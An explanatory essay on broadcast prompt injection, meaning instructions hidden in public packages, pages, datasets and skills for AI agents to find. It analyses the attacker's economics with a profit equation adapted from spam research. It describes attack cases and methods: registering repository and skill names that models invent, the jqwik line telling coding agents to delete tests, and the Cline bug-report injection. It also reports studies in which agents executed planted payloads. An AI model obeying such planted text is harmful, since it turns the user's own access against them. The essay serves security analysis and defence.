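# The economics of broadcast prompt injection planted in widely reused content

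## What broadcast prompt injection is

Broadcast prompt injection is an attack on AI agents in which someone hides instructions in public material, such as a software package or a web page, for any agent to find. The attacker does not know which agents will read the text, or on whose behalf. Most agents will ignore it, but once the text is in place, each additional reader costs the attacker nothing. The attack therefore resembles spam, which succeeds at a tiny rate over a very large number of tries. Computer security explains how the attack works, and the economics of spam and fraud help explain when it would be worth attempting.

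### Agents and the single stream of text

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, picks out the model's requests to use a tool, runs the tool, and adds the result to what the model reads before its next step. The loop repeats until the job is done or another stopping condition is met.

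The model receives a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments it reads) containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier steps, and the web page that the harness has just fetched. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, describes how the same layers of the network process all these tokens, even though some come from sources that deserve trust and others don't.

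Prompt injection is similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form on a website and a careless site runs it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the form's contents to the database as data that it never treats as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model doesn't separate data from instructions; it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

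Developers wrap each stretch of text in a model's input in tags that mark it as the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. When the model's reasoning was correctly tagged, the classifier identified it as reasoning with an average probability of 85 percent. The figure was still 85 percent when the researchers retagged the whole conversation as the user's words, so the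 style of the text outweighed its label.

The gardening test used a small open model, so the exact figures may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. The same team also found that attempts to make agents leak data succeeded more often when the confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier detected the least confusion to 70 percent where it detected the most. An agent can therefore give a planted sentence some of a user's authority if it reads like a user's request.

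Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because whether a sentence is an attack depends on what the user wanted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells its reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to do what the document requires, but it is content to report if the user asked for a summary. Agents also can't refuse all outside instructions. Developers use coding agents to follow the setup steps in a project's README file, as Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) points out.

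Developers therefore have measures that make attacks less likely to succeed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary. Training helps a good deal. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

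Security researchers use the term *indirect prompt injection* for instructions that are hidden in material an agent reads and meant to replace or alter the user's task. The planted instruction is the *payload*. The package, page, repository or dataset that holds it is the *carrier*. A *broadcast injection* is an indirect prompt injection published for any agent that comes across it.

### From planting to action

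In a hypothetical, harmless case, a volunteer who can edit a town swimming pool's web page adds an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI systems to put the pool mascot's birthday in the user's calendar. The instruction is the payload and the page is its carrier.

Some weeks later, a woman asks her assistant to find out when the pool opens on Saturday and to put a swim in her calendar. The model requests the page, and the harness fetches it, strips out the layout and adds the remaining text to the stream. Stripping the layout also removes whatever hid the sentence on screen, so the model receives her request, the opening hours and a line about an otter, all as plain text. Usually it would use the opening hours and make one calendar entry. This time it requests two entries, a swim on Saturday at nine and an otter's birthday in June. The harness checks whether the agent may write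 to the calendar. She allowed that for the swim, so the harness adds both.

The agent could have read the payload without obeying it, and usually would have. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection in a model's input from the success of an attack, so a tool that detects an injection does not show that the attack worked. The attack also relied on the agent's access to the calendar, which the volunteer did not have. An assistant that could only browse would have read the same sentence but could not have carried it out. David C uses an old security term for this, "confused deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can talk into using them.

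In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections, hid six instructions in it and asked his own system about the bins. The software that extracted the page's text discarded two of the instructions. The other four reached the system with nothing to distinguish them from the collection days.

### Sent and fetched

The volunteer at the pool didn't choose a victim, but many of the best-known demonstrations of prompt injection start with one. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes an experiment in which researchers put a payload in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. The target only had to ask Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, and the assistant opened Zoom and streamed the target's video. Emails and shared documents can also carry the payload.

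In attacks like these, the attacker delivers a copy to each victim. The attacker needs the victim's address and a channel that the victim's agent reads, and the attack leaves a copy in the victim's inbox or calendar. But the attacker can tailor the text to each person. For example, one email payload that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 imitated a colleague's follow-up about a company restructuring.

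In a broadcast injection, the victims' own agents fetch the planted text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, and distinguished "passive" delivery, which waits for a system to retrieve the text, from "active" delivery by email. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call these untargeted and targeted, respectively, and note that researchers have paid far less attention to the untargeted kind. Untargeted injection appeals to attackers because it reaches agents that strangers cannot message. For example, a coding assistant on a company laptop may accept no outside messages but still download whatever its task seems to need.

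*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how readily agents fetch outside content. Researchers scanned the websites of large companies and defence contractors for llms.txt files, which site owners write to guide language models. On 120 sites, the file pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain name. The researchers registered a handful of these names and put up harmless packages that would contact their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed. This was not prompt injection, because the packages carried ordinary code and no instructions for a model, but they were run without the researchers sending them to anyone.

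An attacker who broadcasts an injection can reach many agents but doesn't know in advance what task each one will be doing or what tools and policies it will have. Chang and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on these as much as on the planted words. Many of the agents that read the payload will lack the permission it needs, and others will run on a model that doesn't follow it.

A few attacks fall between the two kinds. In another experiment that Schneier on Security recounts, an emailed payload made the recipient's assistant copy it into later emails, so the victims' assistants spread it further. This is still a sent attack because every copy goes to a named recipient, whereas a broadcast needs only one copy in a place where many agents look.

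### Three carriers

Attackers can plant a broadcast prompt injection in many places. Spira and colleagues list GitHub, Hugging Face, Amazon, eBay and Google Maps among the platforms where users can publish material that agents later retrieve, and they observe that many such platforms have no way to detect instructions hidden in it. Their own study concerns attackers who register repository names that models invent by mistake. Most of the places an injection can be planted are packages and repositories, web pages, or datasets, and each type reaches its readers in a different way.

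A package is a bundle of code that other programs build on, and a repository is the online store where a project keeps its code and documentation. A program that uses a package downloads it again on each new machine, and automatic tools propose every new version to the projects that rely on it. TechSpot reported that the developer of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, released a version in May 2026 with a hidden line telling AI coding agents to delete the tests and code that used jqwik. According to *protestware for coding agents* (2026), a user came across the line in an automatic update two days after the release. The library printed it in its normal output, which a coding agent reads to see whether the tests passed. The developer, who objects to generative AI, called it openly communicated resistance, and the release notes did discourage use with coding agents.

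Agents find web pages through search and links. One page can answer thousands of people's questions, and whoever edits it reaches all of their agents. OpenAI says early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions to a Wikipedia article. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found thousands of planted instructions already on the open web. Its definition of web agents includes full browsing agents, chatbots with a search feature, and narrow programs that extract product data or watch a page for changes. A program that watches for changes may read the same page every day, so a page can be read many more times than it has readers.

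People publish datasets for others to copy and reuse, and an agent that sorts, summarises or checks the records has to read them. Common Crawl, an archive of the public web, shows how far a single text can travel this way. Each monthly snapshot holds two to three billion pages, according to Google. Google's security researchers searched the archive for planted instructions in 2026, Khodayari and colleagues did so separately, and both teams found some. An agent that works through those snapshots now will read the same instructions, even if the owner of the original page has since removed them. This is an inference from how agents read, and neither team measured how often it happens.

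### Reading at work and learning in training

Developers also train language models on archives of web text, which makes possible a different kind of attack called training-time poisoning. An attacker plants text in the hope that a developer will train a model on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the poisoned text changes them so that, for instance, the model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears. Every copy of the model then has the same defect, and deleting the original text does not undo it.

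A prompt injection affects only agents that read it during a task, and it does not change the model's weights. If a payload gets an agent to save it in long-term memory, however, it can return in later sessions. Chang and colleagues treat such payloads as a separate category because they need separate defences. The payload is still stored in the agent's notes rather than the weights, so the user can erase it.

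Prompt injection can also take effect sooner than data poisoning. Someone who poisons training data must wait for a developer to collect the text, train on it and release the model, while a payload on a web page can work the same day. Greshake and colleagues concluded that prompt injection takes less skill and money than building a backdoor into a model, and requires almost no knowledge of the model or control over it. In 2023 they suspected that this would give attackers an economic reason to prefer prompt injection.

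Whether a payload that nearly always fails can still be profitable or do great harm depends on how many agents read it, how many obey, and what those agents can do. Google observes that attackers generally weigh the resources an attack requires against its benefits, and that hijacked AI systems have often been too unreliable to carry out what an attacker wanted. But even an unreliable attack can succeed many times if enough agents read it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300,000 agents with the necessary permissions read a page and one in 10,000 obeys the payload. The attacker then controls thirty agents. That may be too few to justify the work of getting the text onto the page, but it may be more than enough if each agent can empty an account, or delete a company's records for no profit at all.

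## The attacker's profit equation, from spam to agents

Spammers had to work out long ago whether a message that almost everyone ignores can make money. Their profit depends on the cost of sending, the profit on each sale, and the conversion rate, the share of emails that end in a sale. Outsiders could estimate the cost and the profit per sale from advertised prices. The conversion rate was harder to estimate because it depends on what hundreds of millions of people do with an unwanted email, and for years the public had only anecdotes. In the best known, from a 2003 Wall Street Journal investigation, one spammer made about one sale for every 2,800 emails. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) replaced the anecdotes with a measurement made from inside a working spam operation.

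### Twenty-eight sales

The operation was Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Most of the infected machines were workers, which sent the spam. The criminals' own servers issued orders containing an email template, a list of addresses, and the links to insert. Other infected machines, called proxies, relayed these orders to the workers. Storm turned any infected machine that outsiders could reach over the internet into a proxy, so the researchers ran eight infected machines in a controlled environment, waited for workers to connect, and edited the orders passing through. The workers sent the same spam to the same people, but its links now led to the researchers' websites.

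One website copied the online pharmacy that Storm advertised, up to the checkout button, which returned an error. The researchers never took payment details, so they counted each attempt to check out as a sale. The other website imitated the fake electronic postcard service that Storm used to spread itself, which told visitors they needed to download postcard software. The researchers offered a harmless program instead, which contacted their server once and quit. They also had to separate people from the crawlers that security companies use to inspect links in spam. Crawlers made 87 percent of the non-image requests to the pharmacy site.

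Between March 9 and April 15, 2008, the eight proxies passed on orders for 469,906,992 emails. About 348 million advertised the pharmacy. The rest belonged to two campaigns that spread Storm, one timed for April Fool's Day.

Mail servers accepted only about 82.7 million of the pharmacy emails, or 24 percent. Spam filters then removed more, but the team could not estimate how many across the internet as a whole. The pharmacy received 10,522 visits, 28 of which ended in an attempted purchase. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails sent, a rate more than 4,000 times lower than the one in the newspaper.

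The postcard campaign did far better, with one person in about 265,000 running the program. Most of the difference arose on the website, where one postcard visitor in 12 ran the free download, while only one pharmacy visitor in 376 tried to buy anything. A rate measured for one request can be badly wrong for another, even when the same machines deliver both. This is probably also true of requests made to agents.

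The 28 orders averaged close to $100 and totaled $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues compared this with a quoted retail price for sending spam, a little under $80 per million emails. At that price, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times its sales. The spammer would also have kept only part of the sales, because online pharmacies of this kind usually paid the advertiser a commission of 40 to 50 percent. Each million emails brought in about $7.90 in sales, and so a little under $4 in commission. The team therefore concluded that buying delivery at retail would make sense only if it were 20 times cheaper.

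Storm nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the botnet's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves and paid nobody for delivery. The emails that spread Storm must have come from the owners, and the pharmacy emails went to almost exactly the same mix of email providers. Both sets of mailing lists also included addresses that Storm had stolen from infected hard drives. Smaller campaigns on the same botnet showed neither pattern, so those may have been paid work for other people.

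A botnet's owner could send another million emails for almost nothing. The main expense was writing and maintaining the software, which the team guessed would cost the wages of two or three good programmers. The eight proxies covered only about 1.5 percent of Storm. Scaled up to the whole network, the pharmacy campaign's sales would have been about $9,500 on each active day, or $3.5 million in a year without pauses, and half of that would have gone to the pharmacy programme. A customer who paid for delivery would therefore have lost a lot of money on the same campaign that could support the botnet's owner.

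These calculations all rest on 28 sales by one botnet in one spring. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their conversion rates to justify assumptions in any other setting, and we can't infer anything about agents from the figure of one in 12.4 million. Their accounting method still applies to agents. An analyst can count how many attempts remain after each stage, then compare the return from those that succeed with the cost of delivery.

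### Cheap attempts and expensive ones

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley extended the spammer's problem to all online crime committed for money. An attack is worth making only if the average gain exceeds the cost. The average must count every attempt, including failures, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash. Herley argued against treating that cost as zero, because if spam cost nothing to send, it would drown out all other traffic, and there is far less spam than that.

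The most important factor is how the cost grows with the number of people attacked. Herley calls an attack scalable if attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Spam, viruses and web pages that attack visitors' browsers are all scalable. The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of people attacked. Examples include writing an email for one particular recipient and guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. At a conference in 2010, Herley said that when rewards grow in proportion to the number of victims and costs do not, "you attack everyone as often as possible," according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

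A broadcast injection is scalable by this definition. It most closely resembles a web page that attacks browsers, since in both cases the attacker prepares one page and the victims' software loads it.

A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and must earn more from each. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that few people are worth the trouble, since fewer than 2 percent of people in the United States have more than the average wealth. The attacker also has to recognise the good victims in advance. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed for the business to be profitable, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Herley compares this with mammograms, which after decades of refinement flag women with cancer only about 14 times as often as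 women without it. An attacker who plants a payload on a public page doesn't need to select victims, because a read by a worthless target costs nothing.

A mass attack also has to be profitable on average, so a trick that works in one case can lose money when tried on a whole population. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) illustrates this with dogs' names. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield.

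Demonstrations of prompt injection are scenarios in this sense. A researcher who gets one assistant to send money to a stranger has shown that the attack is possible, but the attacker's average gain across every agent that would read the same text could still be a fraction of a cent. A low average may partly explain why Google found few advanced payloads in its search of the public web and concluded that attackers had not yet used the published techniques at scale. Attackers may also have been slow to learn the techniques, or may have used them in places that Google did not search.

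The distinction between broad and targeted attacks may be weakening. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) argues that criminals who attack widely have had to treat all victims alike, for instance by encrypting every disk and demanding a ransom, because tailoring the crime took human labour. A language model could instead read each victim's messages and find the best material for blackmail. In May 2025 such attacks were still too expensive to be profitable, according to the paper, which predicted that falling prices would change that. A hijacked agent would reduce the attacker's costs further, since the victim already pays for the model that does the reading.

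### The equation

Spam is profitable when the conversion rate times the profit per sale exceeds the cost of sending one email. At $80 per million emails and a commission of about $50 per sale, a spammer needs 1.6 sales per million emails, or one in 625,000. Volume does not affect whether this condition is met, so at the same conversion rate, a spammer who lost money on 350 million emails would have lost ten times as much on 3.5 billion.

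A broadcast attacker pays a one-time placement cost, F, to write the payload and get it into a carrier. Income comes through a pipeline like spam's, but with different stages.

Agents read the carrier N times before someone removes it or the agents stop visiting. Only a share, a, of these reads is eligible, meaning the agent has the permissions the payload needs. The pharmacy site's crawlers show how far total visits can exceed eligible ones. The success rate, p, is the share of eligible reads in which the agent carries out the payload. Measured success rates vary widely, as the experiments by Ye and colleagues showed.

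A hijacked agent is not yet money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, for example, so thieves need accomplices to forward the money by a route that no bank can undo, and Herley notes that each accomplice is good for only one or two transfers. The attacker therefore turns only a share m of the hijacks into money, and earns an average of v from each of those. The payout per hijacked agent is m × v. Putting the stages together gives:

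profit = N × a × p × m × v − F

The multiplication is exact because each share applies only to what remains after the previous stage, so errors come from the values used. If p comes from a laboratory test of small, cheap models and v from the bank balances of people who use the most careful ones, the product describes a population that doesn't exist. The shares also depend on the payload. If it requires very little, more agents will have the necessary permission and perhaps more will comply, but the attacker will usually earn less.

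### A worked example

The following numbers are all round figures chosen to show how the equation behaves, not estimates of a real campaign.

An attacker spends $5,000 to place a payload in a carrier that agents read 100,000 times. One read in ten is eligible, and the agent obeys in 1 percent of those 10,000 reads, so the attacker gets 100 hijacks. A fifth of the hijacks bring in $200 each. The revenue is $4,000, so the attacker loses $1,000.

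To find the success rate at which the attacker breaks even, set the profit to zero and solve for p:

break-even p = F / (N × a × m × v) = 5,000 / 400,000 = 1.25%

The same can be done for each of the other quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Assumed value | Break-even value, if the rest stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | reads of the carrier | 100,000 | 125,000 |
| a | share of reads that are eligible | 10% | 12.5% |
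| p | success rate | 1% | 1.25% |
| m | share of hijacks turned into money | 20% | 25% |
| v | value of each of those hijacks | $200 | $250 |
| F | placement cost | $5,000 | $4,000 |

Because the five quantities on the income side multiply, a 25 percent rise in any one of them, such as the page's popularity or the attack's success rate, closes the gap. A defender who halves the number of agents that hold payment permissions cuts the attacker's income as much as one who halves the success rate.

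One defense can change several terms in the equation. *SecPO* (2026) describes a way to train models to resist injections. On the open model Qwen3.6-27B, this training cut the attack success rate by a factor of ten, which lowers p, and increased the effort an attacker needed for each success, which raises F.

The attacker in the example earns four cents per read but needs five. Storm's pharmacy emails brought in less than a thousandth of a cent each, so the example assumes that a read earns about 5,000 times as much as a measured spam email. For that to be true, agents would have to be far more obedient than people reading spam, control far more money than a shopper spends on pills, or both. An attacker who earned only as much per read as Storm earned per email would need over 600 million reads to recover $5,000.

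The $4,000 is an average, and a single campaign could do better or worse. If reads were independent, the number of paying hijacks would vary around 20, and the attacker would reach the necessary 25 about one time in six. News coverage of one lucky campaign could make the attack look profitable, although an attacker who ran many would lose money. Reads by copies of the same model are not independent, so the actual number would vary more widely.

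The attacker spends the $5,000 before learning the outcome. After that, each further read earns a little on average and costs the attacker nothing, so even an attacker who now expects an overall loss has no financial reason to take the text down. A spammer who pays for delivery, by contrast, can stop paying for more emails when a campaign is losing money. If the attacker can reuse the payload in a second carrier, F is smaller the second time because the payload is already written.

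None of this restrains attackers who don't want money, which is why Herley treats non-financial attacks separately. The developer of jqwik, who wanted coding agents to delete tests, earned nothing from the hidden line and already controlled the carrier, so F was close to zero. For such an attacker, N × a × p still gives the number of hijacks, but the equation can't be used to predict whether anyone will try.

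### The nearest published models

A limited search of research papers and the web found no published model that combines all these quantities for planted instructions, though several contain parts of the equation above. The equation takes its stages from the study of spam, the rule that attacks must pay on average from Herley, and the division into eligible reads and obedience from research on prompt injection.

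Carlini and colleagues use a toy model adapted from earlier work on ransomware. The value of an attack is the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the exploit. This has the same form as the profit equation, with N × a × p combined into a single count of victims. They use the model to explain why criminals have neglected software with few users. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. They also note that if a tenth of attempted exploits fail, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. With injections, the great majority of attempts can fail, so the success rate needs its own term.

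The closest match is *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), which tested how share-trading agents respond to invented news. Posting one false story costs almost nothing, no matter how many agents read it, and the total effect grows with the number of agents on the same feed. In a replay of real share prices, each agent with $20,000 to spend placed about $16,000 of trades in the direction the attacker chose. To profit, the attacker would have to trade ahead of the agents, which takes capital and a broker. Wang and Saxena estimate that an attacker with both might make about $10 per agent.

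The gap between $16,000 and $10 is a good reason to keep m and v in the equation, since the amount of money an agent moves is a poor guide to how much of it the attacker can keep. But Wang and Saxena's model doesn't fully cover broadcast injection. It concerns false information, which the agent takes as evidence, whereas an injection gives the agent instructions. They also leave the number of agents unspecified, because they know of no published estimate of how many automated readers share a feed, and they include no term for someone taking the false story down.

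Two more abstract models examine when an attacker gives up. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) defines the attacker's payoff as the benefit of a successful attack times the chance that the defender fails to block it, minus the cost of attacking. This is the same break-even calculation as before, applied to a single attempt against a single defender. Attacking is unprofitable once the chance of a block exceeds one minus the ratio of cost to benefit. If an attack costs $1 and would yield $100, the defender has to block more than 99 percent of attempts. At a 95 percent block rate, the attacker would still make an average profit of $4 per attempt.

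*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) accounts for how quickly the defender acts, which the profit equation leaves implicit. It models software vulnerabilities rather than planted prompts. A defender invests first, and an attacker then decides how hard to search for a vulnerability that the defender is also looking for. The attacker gives up entirely if the defender's rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair is above a threshold, which rises with the value of the target and falls as attacks get more expensive.

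### Where agents differ from inboxes

Storm's workers had to send every email to a server that might refuse it, and three-quarters of the pharmacy emails got no further. With a broadcast injection, the agents' operators cover delivery by paying for the connection and the tokens the model reads. One of the oldest ideas for stopping spam is a small charge on every email. Herley observes that any cost that rises with the number of people attacked makes an attack non-scalable, and suggests considering such charges for other mass attacks. They would not work against broadcast injection, because the attacker sends nothing that anyone could charge for, and a charge on reading would fall on the victims.

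Because the placement cost is fixed, extra volume can turn a broadcast attacker's loss into a profit, which it could not do for a spammer who paid retail prices. With ten times as many reads and everything else unchanged, the running example goes from a loss of $1,000 to a profit of $35,000. However, the placement cost, though fixed for any one carrier, tends to be higher for carriers with more readers. Spira and colleagues describe a trade-off between reach and difficulty. Anyone can put a payload on their own web server, where few agents will see it, while a popular resource usually has to be broken into first. An attacker choosing between carriers should therefore compare the placement cost per read, F/N, with the average revenue per read, which is four cents in the example.

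Spammers also email the same person more than once. Storm's 348 million pharmacy emails went to 214 million different addresses. Agents can repeat reads far more often, since one that checks a page every hour reads it more than 700 times a month. The equation counts reads, and repeated reads may be worth much less than new ones.

Suppose the 100,000 reads in the example come from 10,000 agents that read the page ten times each, and 1,000 of these agents are eligible. If each eligible agent has an independent 1 percent chance of obeying on each read, about 96 agents will obey at least once, close to the 100 hijacks in the example. But if 1 percent of eligible agents always obey and the rest never do, the 100 hijacks come from only ten agents. If the attacker can collect from each agent only once, revenue then falls from $4,000 to $400. Real agents probably lie between these extremes, since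 a model's output varies from run to run but the same model is reading the same text for much the same task. For an attacker who can rob each victim only once, a count of page views or downloads is therefore an upper limit on N.

The carrier is also a single point of failure, unlike the individual machines that sent spam. One widely used blacklist listed 81 percent of the Storm workers that sent delivery reports, and half of those it added during the study were listed within an hour and a half. Many mail servers refused email from listed machines, but the campaign continued because Storm had so many others. Nearly 76,000 workers connected to the researchers' eight proxies alone. Emails that had already arrived could also keep earning money. Most visits to the pharmacy came within a day, but a tenth came between a week and a month after the email. Spammers did, however, depend on the advertised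 website staying up and on someone to process the payments.

A payload in one package or on one page has no such reserves. Once the owner or the platform deletes it, it can be read only in copies that others have made. Herley warns that attacks on this scale are hard to hide, and that broadcasting them alerts both defenders and rival criminals. N therefore depends on both how long the text survives and how popular the carrier is. In the running example, removal after 50,000 reads would triple the loss to $3,000, and the attacker makes money only if the text gets more than 125,000 reads.

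## How many agents a planted text reaches, and at what cost

In the worked example, a carrier is worth using only if it costs the attacker less than four cents per read. Obscure carriers have few readers and popular ones are usually hard to enter, so Spira and colleagues conclude that an attacker without the means to break in can't normally reach many agents with a broadcast injection. One way around this, they write, is to acquire an address that agents will visit by mistake. In several other routes, the attacker takes over an address that readers already trust.

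### Names that models invent

A GitHub address contains an owner's name and a project's name. People tend to remember only the project's name, so a user asks a coding assistant to fetch the project by name and the model fills in the owner. If the model guesses an owner that doesn't exist, anyone can register that name and put a repository there. An attacker who does this gets some of the popular project's visitors without touching the project itself.

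Spira and colleagues asked six models for the command that copies each of 15 projects, and gave each model each request 100 times. Ten projects dated from 2025 and were trending on GitHub, and the other five dated from 2013 to 2018. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4 percent of answers about the new projects and 0.9 percent of answers about the old ones. The researchers think the models had seen the old projects in training. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and new project, the model never named the right owner.

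Many wrong answers are useless to an attacker because the invented owner name belongs to a real account or the model wrote a placeholder. Twenty-seven percent of the 6,000 answers about new projects contained an address that an attacker could register. The share ranged from under 3 percent for one project to 58 percent for another.

The attacker also needs different models to make the same mistake. Most mistakes did not transfer between models. Of 1,616 different addresses, only 18 were both available to register and produced by more than one model. But for two of the ten projects, all six models invented the same available address, and it made up about a third of all answers.

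An assistant can avoid the trap by looking the project up first. In tests, Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, gave the correct address 93 percent of the time after a web search and less than 1 percent of the time without one. It skipped the search in about a third of runs. On the new projects, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in Cursor CLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which searched less, was wrong 71.5 percent of the time. The six models all date from 2025, and newer ones may search more reliably. But some popular projects will always be too new for a model to have seen in training.

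To test the whole attack, the researchers chose another trending project, registered the address that models most often invented for it, and asked six coding assistants to fetch the project, usually 20 times each. They counted how often the assistant fetched the false repository, and then how often it carried out the payload inside. These are the results for five of the assistants, with payloads that made the agent run a program:

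| Assistant | Fetched the false repository | Then carried out the payload | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |

Copilot Chat and Cursor CLI have similar totals, but Copilot Chat seldom went to the wrong address and always followed the planted instructions when it did, while Cursor CLI usually went there and followed them about a third of the time. In the profit equation, fetches affect the number of reads, N, and compliance affects the success rate, p. If N already includes only agents that fetched the repository, using Cursor CLI's 25 percent total as p would count the failed fetches twice.

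The samples are small. The 95 percent confidence interval is 18 to 57 percent for the 7 of 20 result and 36 to 92 percent for the 5 of 7 result. Every trial concerned the same project. The researchers owned the false repository and made the requests themselves, and according to their ethics statement they added the payload only to copies on their own machine. The results therefore estimate the share of requests that would lead to the false repository, but not how many requests people make, and N depends on both.

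The team repeated the study on ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills, which are add-ons that give a personal assistant new instructions and tools. They asked an assistant to install 14 skills, ten times each, and in 127 of the 140 trials it chose a name that nobody had registered. They had picked skills with names that looked easy to get wrong, so the rate for the whole marketplace is probably lower. One of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, with 212,000 installs. Anyone who registered a single unregistered name would have received 38 of 40 requests for that skill across four models.

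ClawHub replied that registering a name is not enough, because it scans uploads and blocks malicious ones. The researchers uploaded only harmless copies, so they did not test the scanning, but they cite a separate study that found 824 malicious skills on the site. Placement would cost more if an attacker had to get past a scanner, or if the platform reserved the most likely wrong names.

### Popular packages

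Attackers do get into popular packages. Cline is an AI coding tool distributed through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version that silently installed a second program. That version was live for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

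According to the same post, the attacker got the token by putting an instruction in the title of a bug report. Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming reports, and the agent followed the instruction. If this account is right, a popular carrier can be much easier to compromise than its popularity suggests. But the attacker's instruction reached only the sorting agent. The 4,000 downloads contained an ordinary install script, which runs whether or not any model reads it.

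An attacker who controls a package can usually do better with ordinary malware than with a broadcast injection. At the rates in the running example, 4,000 reads would produce four hijacked agents and $160, while an install script can run on most of the 4,000 machines. Ordinary malware also doesn't need an agent to obey it, which probably helps explain why it accounts for so many of the documented attacks on packages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one such attack, in which one compromised account and one automated build system delivered 32 infected packages to everyone who installed them. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes another, in which a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours on October 29, 2026, in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor.

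Planted instructions make more sense than malicious code where the carrier can't run code, as with a web page, or where the agent has access that a script lacks. Some attackers use both code and planted instructions. Field Effect's *Typosquatting campaign targets npm, CI pipelines, and AI‑driven development* (2026) describes at least 19 npm packages with names resembling those of popular tools. The packages installed a malicious tool server for AI assistants and used prompt injection to collect passwords and keys. Look-alike names take little effort, since the attacker only has to register them and wait for someone to install the wrong package. In April 2026 a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line password manager appeared on npm. *The Butlerian Jihad* (2026) reports that this version stole credentials, copied itself into the victim's own packages and planted text for AI coding assistants.

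In these two cases the malicious code was already running before any assistant read anything, so they are weak evidence of what an injection could achieve alone. The agent played a larger part in the attack described in CodingEagles' *Post-mortem* (2026), a victim's own account. A malicious npm package used prompt injection to hijack the developers' coding agent and spread harmful code through more than eight of their projects.

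Attackers can also spend time making their own carrier popular instead of breaking into one that already is. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing AI skills and later added code to steal credentials. The security company Zenity Labs found one family of these skills with 1.7 million downloads. Anyone who downloaded a skill before the change got a harmless copy, so 1.7 million is not the number of people exposed at the start.

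### Search results and documentation

Agents also choose what to read from search results, and attackers can try to rank highly in them. When an assistant on ClawHub is unsure of a skill's name, it searches the marketplace and may install the top result. Spira and colleagues found that the ranking depends partly on publishers' descriptions. For three skills documented in Chinese, a request in English did not return the real skill in the top ten results, so an imitation described in English would have had little competition. These tests cover one marketplace, and ranking highly in a general search engine may be much harder.

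A campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink seems to have used package documentation to attract coding agents. Its operators, whom the company links to North Korea, published packages for cryptocurrency developers with documentation that made each one look ideal for the job, so an agent looking for a package might pick one. These packages were harmless in themselves but installed others that stole passwords and wallets. ReversingLabs infers from the style and quantity of the documentation that it was written for agents.

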